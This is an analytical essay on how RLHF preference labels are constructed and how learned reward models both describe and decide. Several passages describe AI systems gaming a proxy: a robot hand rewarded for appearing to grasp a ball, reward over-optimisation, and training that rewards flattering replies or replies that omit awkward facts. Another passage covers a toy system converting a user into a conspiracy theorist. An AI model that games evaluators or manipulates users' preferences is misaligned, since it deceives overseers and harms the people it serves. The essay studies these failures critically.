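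A constructed preference can be good or bad, but it can't be judged by whether it matches a preference the person already had. Philippe Delquié, whom Slovic cites, says the process of constructing it should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. Consistency is part of this, but the social security number example shows that people can be consistent about something arbitrary. A more demanding test is whether the person would still stand by the preference after learning how the question had influenced it. The student who had forgotten the odds failed that test, and someone who learned that her price came from her social security number would probably want to reconsider it.

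The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a further difficulty in 1991, in a discussion of informed consent. A doctor who lays out the options for a patient also helps construct the patient's preference through the choice of words and figures. Tversky and Kahneman had shown that people make different decisions when given a 90% survival rate than when given a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same fact. The doctor cannot stay neutral, because every description has some effect. MacLean concluded that the doctor should help construct the preference knowingly, in a longer conversation, and avoid dominating the patient. An AI developer is in a similar position but has a commercial interest in the answer, and its annotators usually cannot discuss the question with it or revise their answers.

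A good process can also support more than one answer. Slovic allows that quite different justifications may be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully. The two students who kept their answers had heard the objections and had learned how their inconsistency could lose them points. Their choices and their prices both pass the test of informed endorsement, and no single score for each bet can represent both.

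## Experiments that change how annotators are asked

The students in the betting experiments judged gambles, and people may behave differently when they compare two chatbot replies. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning annotators to be asked about the same replies in different ways, then comparing their labels. If the labels differ by more than chance would produce, the way of asking affected the labels.

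When two procedures produce different labels, annotators may still have had preferences beforehand that one procedure brings out better than the other. To learn whether a procedure changed the preference itself, researchers have to ask annotators again after it has ended.

### Defending a reply one has rejected

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain the choice with the picture in front of them. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the photo of the face they had turned down. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. When they didn't notice, many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

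In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the test to preference data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, participants saw one reply on a new page and were asked to justify picking it. Four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

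One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other explanation, which described Lucifer as a planet brighter than everything in the night sky except the moon and the sun. The participant praised this explanation for its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

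Invented justifications like this one were a minority, however.

| What the written justification drew on | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The reply on the page, which the person had rejected | 42 (21%) |
| The reply the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Neither reply in particular, as in "Good response. I like it" | 71 (35.5%) |
| An objection that this was the wrong reply | 18 (9%) |

More often, people defended their real choice while looking at the wrong text. One praised a reply for its detail on what Columbus wanted to do, but that detail appeared only in the reply they had picked. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that this was not the reply they had selected, so criticising the reply was not enough. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have stayed silent because they trusted the website or were reluctant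 to complain.

Participants had made their choice before the page changed, and on an ordinary platform that first choice would be the label, so the result doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Participants may also have had a preference. Someone can choose the Venus explanation for a good reason and moments later fail to recognise which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they chose, especially as the selection rule excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording. People notice swaps more often, in a third to a half of trials, when the swap reverses their own moral or political opinions, perhaps because they care more about those.

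The study does give developers a reason to be careful with explanations that annotators write after choosing. A reader of the Lucifer justification would learn nothing about why the participant had picked the other reply.

AI judges have a related weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when they could reread their earlier reasoning. When the record contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. In another condition, Wu correctly described the model's choice but called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering. The median model then changed its choice 91% of the time.

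### Flipping labels at random

Labels sometimes get reversed by accident. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

To measure the damage from reversed labels, Wu trained small reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of them. Wu then tested the models' pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model scores the chosen reply higher, on 8,552 other comparisons with their labels intact. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20%, and 4.5 points at 30%. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies, shrank much faster. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were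 flipped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. If a share $p$ of labels favours A over B, and someone flips a random share $s$ of them, the new share is

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

If 90% of labels favour reply A and 20% of all labels are flipped at random, 74% will favour A. The gap between the two replies' scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A still scores higher. With enough data, random flips cannot change which reply scores higher until they reach 50% of labels, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher.

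Flipping half the labels removes all the information in them and leaves a model guessing, yet it lowered accuracy by only 17.4 points. Flipping 30% therefore removed about a quarter of the accuracy that the model had to lose, so the fall is also more substantial than it looks.

In the reinforcement-learning step, a smaller margin between scores pushes the language model less strongly towards the better answer. As a simpler test, Wu used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies, then scored the selected replies with a model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were flipped, and vanished at 50%. Yet each reward model's own scores for the replies it selected still rose when there were more to select from, as they would for any reward model, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem.

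Randomly flipping labels simulates constructed preferences poorly, because a question's wording or layout can bias all the annotators in the same direction. A reward model may then predict their labels accurately and with a wide margin, and neither of Wu's measures would show that the annotators would have chosen different labels if the question had been asked differently.

Wu also tried flipping the 30% of comparisons with the narrowest margins, where people are probably most open to influence. This changed the smaller model's output on 40% of test comparisons, compared with 23% when Wu flipped those with the widest margins. Flipping the narrowest margins imitates a real change of procedure more closely, but the swap study doesn't measure how many labels such a change would reverse, or in which direction.

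### Teaching people to follow a model of preference

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) intervened before people chose. Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid and compared two short paths. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

An algorithm that learns from such comparisons has to assume something about how people make them. The usual assumption is that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the points earned along it. A rival model assumes that people prefer the path with less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible play. When moves have predictable results,

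$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (\text{partial return} + V_{\text{end}})$$

where $V$ is the most points that the vehicle could still earn from a position.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so driving straight there earns 45 points. On one path, it makes three moves towards the goal. This earns −3 and leaves 48 points within reach, so the regret is 0. On another, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. This earns −1 but leaves only 42 points within reach, so the regret is 4. The path with the coins is better by partial return but worse by regret. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning has a higher partial return than losing, but buying a ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret.

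The experiments tested three ways of moving people towards the partial return model or the regret model. The first showed people each path's partial return or regret while they compared paths, but didn't tell them to use it. The second taught people to calculate one of these numbers and choose by it, and one version then moved them to a different game. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

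| Intervention | Target model | Choices matching it, control group | Choices matching it, intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
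| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people both had large effects in the original game. The new question raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points but did not raise agreement with regret, which people already followed fairly closely. The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten, so a few unusual participants could have affected their percentages.

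Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped to draw attention to where each path was likely to lead, but the question moved people's choices significantly closer to the regret model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants what moves, coins and goals were worth and excluded those who failed a comprehension test, so participants didn't supply the values themselves. The interventions changed how people turned these fixed values into a choice. A survey after the new game suggests that people could follow a rule without fully accepting it. Those trained on partial return made choices that matched it 86% of the time. But when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher partial return was better, they averaged 4.8 on a scale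 where 7 meant always.

Because the researchers knew the correct points, they could also test how influencing people affected the usefulness of their labels. Algorithms that learned from the influenced labels were usually more likely to recover a scoring function that led to near-optimal play, except when people had been trained on partial return. A procedure that influences people's labels can therefore make those labels a better guide to the values behind them.

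Chatbot developers cannot run the same check, because there is no points table for weighing warmth against candour in a reply to a grieving user. If they trained annotators to follow the algorithm's formula, a good fit would show that the training had worked, not that the formula describes how people judge without that training.

### Principles that leave room for judgement

Annotators of chatbot replies usually have only limited instructions. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call annotators' latitude to decide which output is better "alignment discretion". In their example, someone feels tired and can't concentrate, and the annotators' principles favor replies that are accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce anxiety. An annotator who puts reducing anxiety first might choose a reply that recommends rest, while one who puts referral first might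 choose a reply that sends the person to a doctor. Both have followed the principles, but their labels don't record which principle they put first.

The researchers compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. But courts build up precedents gradually, which allows review and correction, whereas a developer can copy an annotator's unexplained choice into millions of conversations at once.

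Buyl and colleagues examined this latitude by assessing which of two replies better satisfied each principle on a list, then comparing the results with the labels in two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily, going against the principles. Reward models trained on the labels could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but RLHF did not reliably pass them on to the language model.

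A choice that looks arbitrary under the researchers' list of principles may follow a principle they left out, such as preferring the funnier reply. The study also analysed existing labels and did not vary what annotators were told, so it can't show whether annotators arrived with a settled order of priorities or worked one out for each pair. If they worked it out for each pair, the format of the question could have influenced the order.

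### Scoring replies and choosing between them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two ways of asking annotators to judge the same replies. Thirteen annotators scored 1,000 replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw those replies in 500 pairs and, for each pair, chose the better reply or called the two equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and converted the scores into a winner or a tie for each pair. The results differed between formats for 59.4% of the pairs.

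In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner. In one case, annotators who compared the replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the replies separately marked the denser one down heavily.

These figures resemble the preference reversals in the betting experiments, but the same students did both tasks there. Here, a different group used each format, and the two groups might have disagreed even if they had used the same one. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others when all of them were choosing between replies. The agreement rate was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between the two formats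 was about 63%. Two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and a single person, so the format may explain some of the disagreement. But most of the 59.4% could be ordinary disagreement between people.

The evidence is clearer for AI judges, because the same model gave both scores and choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and choices conflicted on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, again mostly because of ties. In a smaller test, GPT-4's scores and choices conflicted on 50% of pairs.

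The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 replies from a language model. Human judges evaluated the selected replies against those of another model. When the judges chose between replies, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they scored each reply separately, the choice-trained model's advantage disappeared, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5 for the score-trained model. A developer who both trains and evaluates a model with choices could therefore mistake success in that format for a general improvement.

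### People who know they are training an AI

People may answer the same question on the same scale differently if they know what their answers are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

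In the first experiment, 213 people responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They would receive 5% of their winnings from one randomly selected round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them 15 cents. The researchers told about half of them that their responses would train an AI they would play against in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but treated higher offers about the same.

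People who expected to face the AI they were training could have rejected low offers out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. In a second experiment with 335 people, the researchers therefore told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and about as many as people who expected to face the AI themselves. A webcam icon reminded both training groups that the AI was learning from them, which might have made them feel watched. Government Technology reports that people still gave up money for fairness when the researchers removed the icon.

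The offers stayed the same, but rejecting them could have different consequences. Rejecting $2 ordinarily punishes one stingy player. When an AI is learning from the responses, rejecting it may also improve the offers that strangers receive. Someone could therefore accept $2 in the first case and reject it in the second without any change in preferences.

Annotators usually know that their labels will train a model, so something similar could happen when they compare chatbot replies. They might pick the reply they think an AI should give people, even if they would rather receive the other one. This may suit a developer who wants to learn people's standards for AI, but it could mislead one who wants to predict which reply users will enjoy. The bargaining experiments make this effect plausible but don't show how often it happens with chatbot labels.

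### Changed reports, preferences and values

Suppose an annotator chooses differently when the question is asked in a new way. If she would return to her earlier choice as soon as the old procedure was restored, only her report has changed. If she would keep the new choice, she has probably acquired a new preference. A change in her values would also affect how she judges unfamiliar cases and the reasons she gives.

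The grid-world interventions show that people's reports changed. People carried the partial-return rule into a new game, but they had just learned to follow it, and the researchers did not test whether they would keep using it once nobody expected them to. The comparison of scores and choices has the same limitation, and it is also unclear how much of the difference came from the format. Buyl and colleagues observed discretion without changing anything, and Wu's swaps came too late to affect the labels.

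Other choice-blindness experiments also asked people to choose again. Wu cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues in which swapping faces affected people's later choices, and a 2013 study by Hall and colleagues in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. In these studies preferences changed, at least for a time, but the cause was false information about what people had chosen, which ordinary annotation doesn't involve.

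*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides the best evidence that taking part in AI training has a lasting effect on people. It reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. The researchers invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. The participants returned two or three days later, according to Government Technology, and those who had trained an AI in the first session still behaved as they had then. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit.

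The habit may have formed because training an AI made people give more weight to a concern they already had. People in the control groups also rejected unfair offers, so many participants probably cared about fairness before anyone mentioned AI. Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject such offers.

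None of these experiments shows that anyone's values changed. The shift in voting intentions comes closest, but people can change how they plan to vote without changing the standards by which they judge parties. Researchers could test directly for a change in values by asking annotators about their standards before they start work, assigning them at random to different instructions, and asking them a neutral question weeks later about replies on subjects they had never labelled.

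## Whether a learned value function can describe without deciding

A reward model can accurately predict annotators' labels even if those labels don't record values that anyone held beforehand. Its makers can then make the modest claim that it summarizes how people judge, and take no position on what anyone ought to do. But developers also train AI systems to score highly on such models, and that use needs a different justification.

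### Direction of fit

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should keep his list and swap the margarine for butter. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

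A learned scoring function can have either direction of fit, depending on how people use it, even if its scores are the same. It is a descriptive value function when people use it to state how a population judges, and correct it when the population judges differently. It is a decisional value function when people use it to settle what happens, and change answers, behaviour or allocations to match the scores.

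In RLHF, the same reward model first describes annotators' preferences and then decides which replies the language model learns to write. While engineers fit the reward model, they use the annotators' labels as the standard. If annotators prefer a blunt reply over a gentle one for a grieving user, but the reward model scores the gentle one higher, training adjusts the scores to match the labels. The engineers then stop updating the reward model and train the language model to write replies that score higher. If a blunt reply scores badly, training now makes the language model less likely to write it, even if annotators would have liked it. Developers can later collect new labels and refit the reward model, so that it describes preferences again until the next round of language model training.

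### What optimisation does to a good description

An error that hardly matters when a reward model is used to describe the quality of answers can ruin it as a target for optimization. Suppose that 99% of a language model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores them exactly right. The other 1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them a score of 2. If a developer tests the reward model on random pairs of answers, it will put at least 98% of the pairs in the right order. The developer then has the language model write several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If any of those answers is worthless, the developer will keep a worthless one.

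| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Choosing from ten answers helps because about 90% of these batches contain no overrated answer. But 63% of batches of 100 contain at least one, and then an overrated answer is always chosen. The reward model is equally accurate in every row of the table, but a larger batch is more likely to include one of its rare errors.

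Researchers call this over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy score lowers the true score. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested for over-optimisation using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Other researchers later found the same pattern with methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. The gold model made the true score measurable, but it also supplied a single unchanging standard, which human annotators may not provide.

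Over-optimisation can also occur when the reward model predicts the labels perfectly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A function that predicted their approval would have described the evaluators correctly, but used as a training target, it would have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

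### What a utility function describes

Decision theorists have long known that a function can describe someone's choices without playing any part in producing them. Suppose a woman ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. If each drink gets one point for every drink she ranks below it, tea gets 2, coffee 1 and water 0. She always chooses the available drink with the most points, even though she ranked the drinks before they had any points. The method works for any finite list of options as long as she can compare every pair and never ranks them in a circle.

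Results of this kind are called representation theorems. The best known, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, covers gambles and adds two conditions. For any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. And mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, must not change which she prefers. If her preferences meet all the conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

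$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of outcome $x_i$. Set tea at 1 and water at 0. If she likes coffee exactly as much as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, the utility of coffee is 0.7. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that these theorems support the practice of inferring utilities from choices. They establish that some function fits a consistent pattern of choices, but not that the chooser calculates it, that it measures her welfare, or that anyone should maximise it. For example, if an annotator always picks the longer reply, her ranking is consistent and word count is a utility function for her choices. Real labels often fail the theorems' conditions, as preference reversals show. The theorems then don't apply, and a reward model fitted to such labels is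 a statistical approximation.

A behaviourist about preference thinks that a utility function is wrong only if it gets the choices wrong, while a mentalist thinks that it can also be wrong about what causes them, such as the strength of a desire. The Bradley–Terry formula can include a number $\beta$ that multiplies the gap between two options' utilities. It measures how reliably someone picks the better option, from 0 for random choice towards infinity for perfect choice. A careless annotator with a strong preference ($\beta = 1$ and a utility gap of 2) picks the preferred option 88% of the time, and so does a careful annotator with a mild preference ($\beta = 2$ and a gap of 1). A behaviourist sees two descriptions of the same pattern of choices. A mentalist thinks that the two annotators differ, although no number of these labels could reveal the difference.

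Under behaviourism, a learned function counts as descriptive as long as it matches people's choices. Behaviourism offers less support for using the function as an optimisation target. Optimisation tends to produce answers unlike any that annotators compared, so there are no choices for the scores to summarise. A developer who trusts the scores for those answers is making the mentalist assumption that the function has captured whatever leads people to choose. A behaviourist could appeal to the choices people would make if shown the new answers, but could check only by showing them. Behaviourists and mentalists both need a further argument to get from what people prefer to what a system should do.

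### Delphi's verdicts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system for predicting people's moral judgements of everyday situations. Delphi returned "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child".

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from a language model that already answered common-sense questions. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from existing datasets, which drew on sources such as the Dear Abby advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. More than 1.4 million of these entries came from one dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb, which the researchers expanded by rephrasing rules, adding context and reversing some rules for Delphi to reject. They took inspiration from the philosopher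 John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them.

The researchers reported an accuracy of 92.8% for Delphi, compared with 82.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3 when it had thirty worked examples. These figures are averages from evaluations in which crowdworkers assessed each system's answers. This is an easier test than matching answers people had already given. When Delphi had to classify actions as good, bad or up to the individual, it matched the existing label 80.4% of the time.

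Jiang and colleagues called the system descriptive and did not endorse the judgements in their data. Talat, Blix and colleagues reject that description in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that because a moral judgement ranks actions as better or worse, a system that generates such judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Researchers who wanted only to describe a population's morals would justify the method by comparing it with surveys and behavioural experiments, and would not need the "moral textbook" for machines that Jiang and colleagues said they were providing. Conflicting opinions are also expected in a description, but they become contradictions when a system has to draw one set of verdicts from them.

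Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging opinions doesn't produce a moral truth. The average of a crowd's guesses about an ox's weight can come close because the ox has a weight. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some places a majority holds it, but that doesn't make discrimination right. Moral views change through argument, and nobody can argue with a model or hold it responsible.

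The critique does not sufficiently distinguish reporting a judgement from making one. A newspaper can report that most of its readers think eating horse meat is wrong without condemning it. Talat and colleagues grant that a good model could at best reproduce the results of polling the population behind the data at the time of collection, which would be a description. Delphi's outputs were not worded as reports. "It's wrong" is a verdict, whereas "most of these US crowdworkers would call it wrong" is a prediction that a survey could refute. The critique therefore succeeds against Delphi as its makers first presented it, but not against every attempt to predict moral judgements.

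*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents the system more cautiously than the 2021 paper did. The 2021 paper reported how often Delphi "predicts the correct judgment", while the later one reports how often its predictions match crowdworkers' labels and acknowledges that those labels came mainly from educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that researchers who start from principles must choose the principles, whereas those who start from many people's judgements can rely less on their own values, though they cannot exclude them. They add that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

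Yet Jiang and colleagues did not always treat people's judgements as the standard. In one test they used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They gave Delphi 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property" and counted every verdict that disagreed as bias, which came to 1.3% of the total. If the crowdworkers were prejudiced, an accurate description of their views would have included the prejudice. The researchers then gathered more labels, many on questions of race and gender, and trained a version that lowered the figure to 0.7%. They say they want principles of justice to constrain the patterns in people's judgements, as Rawls recommended in his later work. That is a good reason to change the system, but it concerns what the verdicts ought to be, not how accurately they describe people's views.

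Researchers have also used Delphi to make decisions. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose between candidate sentences in a story generator, to make the stories more morally appropriate. Other researchers used it to steer game-playing agents towards social norms.

### When factual labels train a judge

A function can describe people accurately and still judge badly on their behalf if it describes their answers to a different question. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each prohibited three features. One group of participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant marked at least one prohibited feature. Another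 group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and gave reasons. For every rule, twenty people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

The factual questions produced more violations, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods should have agreed, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has a prohibited feature. Some of the gap may come from combining three answers. If someone has a 20% chance of marking each of three doubtful features, independently, the chance of marking at least one is 49%. But people who had read the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features, so this isn't the whole explanation. The gap also remained when the researchers gave the factual group some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. The researchers suggest that people are more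 lenient in doubtful cases when deciding whether something breaks a rule, perhaps because a mistake then seems more serious.

The researchers also trained AI models on each set of answers and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and more often flagged violations where people saw none. Corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels would have reduced accuracy by about as much.

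Both sets of answers may be sincere and accurate. The factual answers describe how people perceive a meal, and the others describe when they would judge that someone had broken a rule. Similarly, annotators who rated online messages for hostility without knowing that a high rating would suspend the sender's account might rate them more harshly than they would as moderators. A system trained on their ratings would then suspend people whom the annotators would not have suspended.

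### Fitting a kidney-exchange rule to public opinion

Even when people answer the right question, someone has to decide how to act on the answers. Kidney exchanges help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them by matching each donor with a patient from another pair. A computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018), Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people online to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and used the scores to break ties in simulated exchanges.

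Suppose the scores imply that 70% of people would favour giving a kidney to a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old. That figure also reflects the 30% who disagree, but a tie-breaking rule based on it would give the kidney to the younger patient every time. A lottery with odds of 70 to 30 would match the public's choices more closely, and a hospital might also reasonably ignore age. The survey doesn't determine which of these rules is right, so whoever adopts one has made a decision and can't tell the older patient that the system merely describes public opinion.

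### The case for a purely descriptive function

Someone could accept all of this and still maintain that a learned function can remain a description if people are careful with it. That argument has three premises:

- People's judgements exist independently of the function.
- The function only predicts those judgements.
- Using the function leaves the judgements unchanged.

If all three hold, the function is like a weather forecast, which can be right or wrong about the rain but doesn't cause any.

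Evidence that people construct preferences while answering does not refute the claim of independence, because it shows only that their judgements depend on the question, not on the function. An annotator's click is a fact about how that person answered, and a function can predict such clicks however they came about. The function then describes how people answer under a particular procedure, and anyone reporting the results should specify that procedure.

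Independence fails more seriously when a model's outputs become part of the procedure. To collect labels for the improved version of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues showed annotators Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries and asked them to correct any they thought wrong. An annotator with no firm view may have left an answer alone, in which case the new version would have learned a judgement that came from the old one.

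A developer who wants to describe values, and not just clicks, needs a stronger kind of independence. Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator attaches a fixed weight to each feature of an AI system's behaviour and gives feedback based on the features she believes are present. For example, if developers know she thought a robot hand was holding a ball when it was only hovering, they can attribute her approval to grasping rather than hovering. This is a promising way to correct for mistaken beliefs, but if she works out the weights while answering, there is no fixed set to recover.

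Whether a learned value function only predicts people's choices depends on its use. A research team uses it only for prediction when they publish its predictions alongside survey results and revise it when the two differ. In RLHF, the function does more than predict once developers use its scores to train the language model. A critic might add that a single pooled score is not pure prediction even before that training, because ranking answers by it can amount to using a voting rule that nobody in the population chose. A researcher can avoid that problem by predicting what share of people would choose each answer in each comparison, without combining the shares into one ranking.

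### Feedback from AI systems to their users

The premise that use leaves judgements unchanged is the hardest to defend, because people spend time with the systems their judgements help to train. Suppose that 55% of users prefer answers with bullet points, so a reward model scores such answers higher and the trained system always writes them. If a tenth of the remaining users come to like bullet points after each round of training and use, the share rises to 59.5%, then 63.6%, and reaches 84% after ten rounds. A developer who refits the reward model after each round will find it accurate every time, although the earlier models helped to enlarge the majority that the later ones describe.

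Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such effects with a formal model. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. In their version, the reward depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. The designer therefore has to choose which version of the person evaluates each action. Two of the possible objectives are

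$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action. Under the real-time objective, people judge each action as they are at that moment. Under the initial objective, they judge everything as they were at the start.

In one example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea, so the first exposure scores -100 points. Once he has changed, he values each further exposure at 100 points. Under the real-time objective, the second exposure cancels the loss and the third brings the total to 100, so converting him is the best strategy over three or more steps. Under the initial objective, the system leaves him alone. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy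 theorist, the best strategy under the initial objective would be to keep him one, and to convert him back if he later changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF for language models to an objective in which the person judges the whole interaction at the end. Annotators compare replies after reading them, so training can reward a reply that wins them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. They examine eight objectives in all and find that each could either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals allows a strategy only if every version of the person the system could produce likes it at least as much as inaction. For Bob, this rules out everything except inaction.

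These toy examples use invented rewards, so they show that a training objective can favour changing people but don't measure how much any chatbot does so. There is some experimental evidence that digital platforms affect attitudes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised. The study tested the effect of a whole social network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a learned scoring function.

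A learned value function can influence what people value without deciding it. An opinion poll may encourage some voters to back the leading candidate, but pollsters still revise their figures when people vote differently. However, influence can also remove the evidence that would lead anyone to revise the function. If people's tastes move towards the function's scores, the two will eventually agree, even if the scores were wrong at first.

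### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose rules for how the systems do so. They distinguish four layers of preference, from immediate wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They say a system should try to improve people's lives under five constraints. It should avoid setting the layers against one another, and people should endorse what happened when they look back on it. The system should change their preferences only within limits, should not worsen the factual errors behind those preferences, and should keep their options open when it is unclear what they want.

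The limit on influence compares a person's expected preferences under the AI system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two preference states, and $B$ is the total influence designers allow. A second limit applies to each step, so a system can't use up all of $B$ in one conversation.

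Someone has to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the allowance. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve values. For a teaching system, they suggest that the right baseline might be a human tutor, since teaching is meant to change people. Their test of endorsement also relies on people's views at the end, when Bob approves of having become a conspiracy theorist, so the constraints on influence and factual error would have to prevent his conversion.

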